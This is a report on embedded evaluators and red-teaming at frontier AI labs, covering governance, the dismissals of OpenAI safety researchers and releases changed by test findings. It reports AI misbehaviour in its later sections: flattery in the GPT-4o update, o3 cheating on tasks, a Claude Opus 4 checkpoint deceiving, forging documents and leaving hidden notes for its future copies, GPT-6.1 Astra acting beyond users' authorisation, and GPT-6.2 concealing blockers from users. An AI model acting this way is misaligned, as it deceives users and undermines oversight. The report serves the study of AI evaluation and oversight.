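On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), President Trump and most of the largest American technology companies supported the idea, but nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to.

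Evaluators soon published their own terms in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it on 18 September, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several testing organisations. The signatories wanted evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, to speak directly to its board and to control what they wrote. The company could ask for redactions only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. Companies should also embed several organisations and let them say where they disagreed. Unflattering conclusions should not lead to retaliation by the company or a loss of funding.

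Under the letter's clause on commercial ties, AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, tie its reward to its findings, or have other significant business with it. They could still pay for the evaluation itself. The clause is stricter than a ban on buying good results. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, would have failed this test because it also did consulting work for Enron.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two firms announced a partnership in December 2025 and jointly run a business group, so Accenture could lose much more than its fee by offending Anthropic. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

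Non-profit evaluators also have ties to funders and AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk, and that staff move between evaluators and AI companies. Page Hedley, who signed the letter as head of the evaluator Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Some evaluators have rules on conflicts of interest. Apollo Research, for instance, excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation concerned.

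### What embedded evaluators would examine

Apollo wants the developer to state specific claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify and report on publicly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may amount to little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors:

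1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect any reasoning that led to it.

An evaluator could refute some of these claims more easily than others. A single clear attempt in the company's records would disprove the third. The fourth is much harder to assess, since reasoning that nobody detected leaves no obvious trace.

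METR's proposal of October 2026 focuses more on things that have already gone wrong. METR wants to analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour. Evaluators would read records of what the model did, interview employees, and study the training conditions that might have encouraged its behaviour. METR would also assess whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. METR thinks evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Incidents give evaluators something definite to investigate even if the developer has made no precise claims, which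 partly answers Cotra's complaint.

### Access and dependence

Evaluators with deeper access depend more on the company that grants it. A university researcher who loses an account can test another company's product. An embedded team may spend months learning how one developer trains its models. Much of that knowledge will be useless elsewhere, and only that developer can invite the team back.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the hope of future access can influence what evaluators report now. He examined AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that the open letter cites as an example, and concluded that it could not prevent this. He also complained that its employment check missed recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Stricter rules could close those gaps, but access would be just as valuable to evaluators. A common fund would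 not change that, because it could replace a lost fee but not provide a model checkpoint.

Evaluators with the deepest access to a company will also tend to be the most restricted in what they can say about it. Apollo Research notes that training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so a company can let evaluators study it on the company's own computers and limit how much leaves them. Such limits don't protect an important idea about how to train a model, which may fit into a sentence that an evaluator will remember, so the usual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement.

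Evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators. The open letter asks for candid conversations with staff, but its clause on retaliation covers only the evaluators.

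Apollo hopes to reduce this dependence by spreading its work across many developers, so that no single refusal could end it, but this requires most of them to take part. Evaluators can also insist on the right to say what they could not examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to this in November, in one of four agreements that Mowshowitz thinks fall short of Altman's pledge. A company that has publicly promised to admit evaluators may find it embarrassing to expel one after a bad report, especially if few others have the same skills. Apollo acknowledged in July that regulation could make some of this access compulsory, but it did not expect that to happen in time, so its plan relies mostly on developers' consent.

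## Who inside a firm can act on a finding

An outside evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding, but only people inside the company can delay a release, restrict a model or assign engineers to repair it. Developers' safety frameworks identify these people in varying detail. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, senior managers make these decisions. Testers' influence depends on who reads their results first and whether anyone can overrule a manager who dismisses the findings.

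### OpenAI's path from test to decision

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, which was expected to run evaluations, forecast risks and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework*, the group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

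The leadership can approve or reject this advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. In October 2025, as part of its agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI confirmed that the committee could halt a release even if it was permissible under the company's own thresholds. The committee can therefore act on a finding even if the chief executive is reluctant to. But if a tester's warning has dropped out of the reports on the way up, as the engineers' doubts did at NASA, the committee will not learn of it unless the tester can reach its members herself.

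In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. If a model's remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A tester who later finds that one of these conditions has come about could argue, on the company's own terms, that it should reopen its decision.

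OpenAI still decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making what it calls a "holistic judgment", based on test results and the tests' reliability. This discretion can make a company more cautious. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule that out. The same discretion would let leaders discount an alarming result because they doubted the test method.

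A finding is also easier to act on when the firm has already set a threshold for that risk. OpenAI has three tiers for cyberattacks and three for chemical and biological weapons, but its approach to harmful manipulation is exploratory and has no comparable tiers. A tester who shows that a model can help someone build a known biological weapon can point to a tier that calls for safeguards, but one who shows that it can talk people out of voting has to persuade her managers that the result matters before they can discuss a response. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may suit many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

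OpenAI has been revising its rules since the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August 2026 it disclosed that it was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later it was still applying the existing version to Astra. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation for any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning to continue. A framework to codify this was still in progress.

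By November, OpenAI had introduced safety reviews before both internal and external deployment. Reviews now start earlier, when less money and publicity depend on the result. OpenAI added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. If some determinations can go ahead without the advisory group, whoever chooses which ones to refer has considerable power over what the group hears.

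### The other four companies

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model after staff reported on its capabilities and safeguards. Jared Kaplan, the officer at the time, was also the company's chief science officer. Before deploying a model, the two had to share their decision, the capability report and the feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. The policy did not give either body a vote on each release. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

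In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop on their own, less careful ones will set the pace. That may be true, but the change weakens an internal critic's position. Under the old pledge, an employee who proved that the safeguards were inadequate had established a reason to stop. Now she may also have to convince her superiors that the company can accept the delay, and they know far more than she does about its commercial position. OpenAI creates a similar difficulty by reserving the right to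 adjust its requirements when a competitor releases a risky model.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigns decisions to committees. When a model reaches an early-warning threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve a response plan. Google gives three councils as examples but does not specify which one prevails if they disagree. According to its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, a group outside the model's development team runs what Google calls assurance evaluations, and developers receive only high-level findings. This keeps developers from training on the test but gives them less information about what to fix.

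Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, executives responsible for AI governance receive the assessment and a recommendation, and they or their delegates make the final decision. Employees can raise concerns anonymously, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines when needed. A leadership team can then approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

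Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version. "Not stated" means the company does not give the answer in that document, though it may have done so elsewhere.

| Company and version | Who tests, and to whom they report | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can stop a release | What the board sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, with later additions | Preparedness team, reporting to the Safety Advisory Group (2023 version) | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The committee oversees decisions; which test records it receives is not stated |
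| Anthropic, May 2025, before version 3.0 | Internal teams; reporting line not stated | Staff who prepare the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated | The decision, the capability report and the feedback, before deployment |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A group outside the development team (2024 report); reporting line not stated | Not stated | Governance councils | Not stated | Not stated |
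| Microsoft, February 2025 | A separate AI red team, among others; reporting line not stated | Staff who assess the model | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Not stated | Board oversight, without details |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not stated | Research and product teams, with other reviewers when needed | A leadership team | Not stated | Not stated |

An outsider can usually learn which managers approve a release, but not how testers' findings reach them, whether anyone else can stop the release, or what the board later reads. None of the five companies gives the person who ran a test the formal power to block a release.

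### The banking standard

Banks use mathematical models to price loans, estimate losses and decide how much risk a trader may take. The people who build or use a model often gain from it, so they have little reason to look for its faults. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. This definition is also useful for judging internal criticism at AI companies, whether or not bank supervisors still apply the 2011 wording.

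Under the guidance, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Critics have better incentives when they work separately from the model's developers and when the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. They need enough technical skill to understand what they are criticising. Their influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation, and support from senior managers. The supervisors also expected control staff to have authority to restrict how the bank used a model.

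AI companies probably do best on competence. The people who had Astra attack a web browser were security experts, and Microsoft's red team had worked on more than 100 products. Incentives are harder to judge because companies publish little about how they pay or promote someone whose finding delays a launch. Google and Microsoft do keep some testers apart from developers, but many employees hold shares or options, which are worth more if the company does well.

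Influence is the weakest of the three, at least formally. A bank's control staff could restrict a model, whereas an AI company's testers send a report to people who can. OpenAI arguably gives more explicit authority to an automated alarm than to a human red-teamer, because it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. No comparable rule supports a person who reports a worrying pattern from a week of open-ended testing. She may still have great informal influence, but that depends on her reputation and on who is in charge.

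Reviewers with formal authority can also fail to mount an effective challenge. In January 2012 JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring the risk of a large trading portfolio. The bank's 2013 report on the losses found that the trading unit had pressed them to hurry. A spreadsheet that fed the model divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the portfolio look safer than it was. The bank lost about $6 billion on the trades, partly because of the faulty model. The model needed the reviewers' approval, but they lacked the time, and perhaps the standing, to insist on a proper check.

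A bank can also compare a model's forecasts with what borrowers later do, so a validator who was right can often prove it within a few years. A red-teamer who warns of a rare disaster may never be able to prove she was right, so she needs more support from senior managers than the validator does.

### What people in these jobs report

Interviews with people who do this work reveal obstacles that frameworks leave out. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", Silicon Valley employees responsible for ethics across many departments of their companies. In corporate language, owning a project means overseeing it without necessarily controlling the people who carry it out. Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners had to work within their companies' existing beliefs, including that technical problems have technical solutions and that the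 market limits what a company can do. It was easier for an ethics owner to propose a better tool for detecting bias than to propose abandoning a profitable product. The interviews predate ChatGPT and cover ethics work in general, so they don't show how a company responds to a dangerous-capability test with a set threshold.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Sanna Ali and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with technology workers who were trying to build ethics into products. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) summarises three obstacles from that study: product launches took priority, ethical concerns were hard to express in the numbers their companies valued, and reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on. When there was no dependable procedure for raising a concern, the person who raised it bore the risk personally. Workers from marginalised backgrounds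 were particularly exposed.

Reorganising a company can slow its response to red-team findings more than people might expect. Suppose a red-teamer spends a year learning which engineer can fix a faulty filter and which vice-president will take a call on a Friday evening. If the company then merges two divisions, her next finding may take three weeks to reach someone who can act on it, even though the published framework is unchanged and every committee still exists.

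Ren and colleagues applied this kind of inquiry to red-teaming by interviewing 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. They attribute many of the weaknesses they found to resistance and inertia within organisations. Companies often failed to notice subtle risks to vulnerable users until a product was in use, and vulnerable red-teamers were at the margins of their organisations. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, which would leave more time to change the product in response to a finding than a final round of testing before launch would.

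The evidence is suggestive but limited by its sample. Ren and colleagues recruited people through professional and social networks and then asked them to suggest others. Their breakdown by employer covers only 15 people, possibly because they excluded two who tested AI for textile factories. Of the 15, six worked inside technology companies and five were university researchers. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and their average age was 26. People this junior would lack standing in most organisations, so the study cannot tell whether participants had little influence because they were red-teamers or because they were new. It also does not show how often the same problems occur at the largest American developers, where many safety researchers are well known and could easily find another job.

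Critics without formal power sometimes gain influence by using the authority of procedures their colleagues already respect. Ren and colleagues cite research by Deng and others showing that practitioners can attach fairness checks to reviews a company already requires, such as privacy assessments. They also cite Widder and others, who found that companies often treated ethics work as a low-status chore and gave it to women or members of other underrepresented groups. A company can therefore have many people doing this work and still give them little influence.

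### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, were already known for their work on AI safety. Before joining the company, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Its co-authors included Wang, later a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for pacing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

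The most detailed account of what happened is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. During the summer, employees of several AI companies discussed new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

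Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak talked with him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

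On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but also expressed concern about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the three had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

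OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that their safety concerns played no part. In its statement of 9 October, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that spirited criticism was part of its daily work, and that it forgave good-faith mistakes. It told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

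OpenAI also agreed with much of what the researchers wanted. It accepted that preserving the ability to monitor advanced models requires the whole industry, including OpenAI, to commit to it, and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. It declined to discuss the evidence because it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him orally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. He also defends disappearing messages as a common security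 practice in Silicon Valley.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. The researchers said in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. He called the dismissals pretextual. But he later said part of him wished the cause had been a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

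Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had given her access for recruiting, and Wang says she asked for its removal nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately without sharing the contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

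OpenAI has not publicly identified the information that the three mishandled or the rules they broke. Nobody has shown who gave The Information its story, and Greenblatt denies that he leaked confidential information to it. The researchers' advocacy and the leak investigation both came shortly before the dismissals, so the timing does not settle the motive. Wang's support for pacing cannot explain much by itself, given how many people signed the letter. It would help to know whether OpenAI also dismissed other employees questioned by security staff who had used Signal in the same way but had not pressed safety concerns. If it did, its explanation would become more plausible, and if they kept their jobs, the researchers' explanation would.

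Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds, its staff know that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs, two of them after dealings with outside researchers, but not which acts to avoid. A cautious engineer may respond by telling an evaluator only what is already in writing. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His report is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but frightened employees would be unlikely to come forward publicly.

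The case has a precedent in OpenAI's dismissal of two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, which Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI does need to protect its secrets, but an outside safety researcher may need a description of a new model design to judge whether people can still monitor the model.

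The three addressed their letter to the board and the bodies that oversee OpenAI's decisions, including the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists METR among its first four assessors. OpenAI also set out protocols for employees' discussions with assessors and for resolving disputes, the kind of clear rules Korbak had asked for. Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company and to keep its pause on models until independent oversight existed.

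## Whether findings change what is released

A changed release is the clearest evidence that someone with power acted on a tester's finding. Since 2024, a handful of cases have become public in enough detail to compare what testers found with how the company responded. In some, the company launched on schedule after cutting tests short or setting aside a warning. In others, it fixed, restricted or abandoned the model. Most of these cases involve OpenAI, so they are poor evidence about the rest of the industry.

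### Launch dates and testing time

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, speech and images. Two months later The Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had set the date in advance and that safety staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. One source said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. METR and Apollo Research also tested GPT-4o, but only after customers had begun using the text version.

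It is unclear whether the hurry hid anything serious. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that a later analysis had put the model above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated persuasion a borderline medium risk, and the company's framework allowed release at that level.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to complete evaluations that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI attributed the shorter reviews to automation, which can speed up a fixed set of questions but does less to find faults that nobody has thought to look for.

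METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release. It called this a relatively short time and expected that more effort would have revealed greater abilities. Even so, it caught the model trying to cheat in roughly 1–2% of its task attempts. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator was "more than two weeks", with a cap on the number of queries. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, answered that it had commissioned no independent tests of dangerous abilities before release. Access periods have not obviously grown longer since then, as Apollo had three days with Astra in 2026.

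Short tests can be useful. In April 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that defeats the model's defences across many kinds of request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired the weakness, and that its own external red-teaming confirmed the repair. The institute, however, could not properly test the final configuration. The finding changed the product, but customers had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the change had worked.

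None of these cases shows that OpenAI ignored a finding that should have stopped a launch. The harm from a short test comes earlier, when testers have too little time to make such a finding.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI released an update to the model despite a prior warning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

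The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The candidate then went through review, where it generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and tests for deception and invented facts had been used more to track progress than to block launches. The small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, a step it informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour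 felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague unease, and it released the model on the basis of the numbers. The company's account does not identify who made the decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not working as intended, and late that night staff changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

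The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the day the account appeared, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). OpenAI largely agreed, and called the launch "the wrong call". Its decision to launch also fits Power's worry that organisations come to prefer findings they can count. But the A/B test had a more basic defect. It measured whether users liked the model, so flattery, the fault it was supposed to reveal, was likely to raise the score.

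The managers' decision may still have been defensible. Testers who spend days with every new model will often feel that something is slightly off. Overruling them this time was reasonable, despite the bad outcome, if nine in ten of their earlier misgivings had been false alarms, but careless if most had proved right. OpenAI did not disclose how many had come to nothing.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as formal grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the review, give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions, sometimes let volunteers try a model before wider release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

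### A warning about Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic published a much blunter warning in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research had tested an early checkpoint in scenarios where deception would help the model reach a goal. The checkpoint deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either internally or to the public. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading software, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked.

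Anthropic did not release that checkpoint. It said its own staff had seen similar behaviour, and attributed much of it to the model's excessive obedience to harmful instructions, which Anthropic had not yet corrected. Apollo's scenarios often told the model to pursue a goal at all costs. After further training, Anthropic judged the final model about as prone to strategic deception as models it had already released, and launched it.

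This example is a good argument for testing early, when Anthropic could still fix the problem with more training. It is weaker evidence of Apollo's influence, because Anthropic already knew about the behaviour and might well have corrected it without Apollo's advice. Few companies would want to sell a model in that condition. Apollo's published results also cover only the early checkpoint, so the claim that the final one was acceptable rested on Anthropic's own tests.

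### Restricting GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert judgement and tests from the previous few days that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. A model can reach that level by exploiting unknown flaws unaided, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

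Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of tasks for attacking known flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two more flaws that nobody had reported. On 1 September OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level.

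OpenAI at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through a programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards could also mistakenly block ordinary customers' legitimate work that had nothing to do with security. Everyone else still got the model within a month of the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically over its hacking ability.

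### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said on 28 September that it had dropped its plan to put Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within what users had authorised and in telling them what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify these evaluations.

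Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up when a task got hard. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it also carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI could not simply remove this behaviour and keep the persistence. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns to the company's own researchers.

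This looks like the promise of May 2025 being kept. A behavioural fault that involved no malicious user stopped a major launch. Feffer and colleagues suspected that conflicts of interest might keep in-house teams from ever recommending that a launch be stopped, and this case counts against that suspicion.

What happened next is harder to interpret. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional work. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A similar problem was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI disclosed the finding in its *GPT-6.2 System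 Card* (2026), which has a separate page on what the company calls "blocker deception".

GPT-6.2 may have been much more honest than GPT-6.1 and only slightly less honest than GPT-6. If so, the delay achieved most of its purpose. Alternatively, GPT-6.2 may have been as dishonest as GPT-6.1, and the company had become more willing to accept the fault. Vaughan's account of NASA gives a reason to check for the second possibility. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without GPT-6.1's results on the same test.

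### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

The proportion of these findings that changed a release is not a reliable measure of how much influence red-teaming has, because companies have a large say in which findings become public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers' pre-release results were under confidentiality agreements or needed its approval, and that it had the final say over what went into its system cards. Testers could publish freely only about the released model. In September 2026 Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test the previous May. Google made the disclosure after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

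The most effective findings can be the least visible to the public because the problem is fixed before release. Suppose a tester discovers that a checkpoint will reveal one customer's files to another, and an engineer corrects it within two days. The model comes out on time two months later, and the company may see no reason to mention the finding. The Claude Opus 4 case is public only because Anthropic chose to publish advice about a model that it never sold.

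Delays are ambiguous in another way. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, later released as gpt-oss, because the company needed more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reported that it was the second postponement that summer. Altman did not mention any particular fault in his post, so he may have had a worrying result or merely too few results, and the model may also have needed other work.

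In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, citing both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The company might have paused for either reason alone. It had already halted some work on its research computers immediately after the incident, before reaching any conclusion about Astra.

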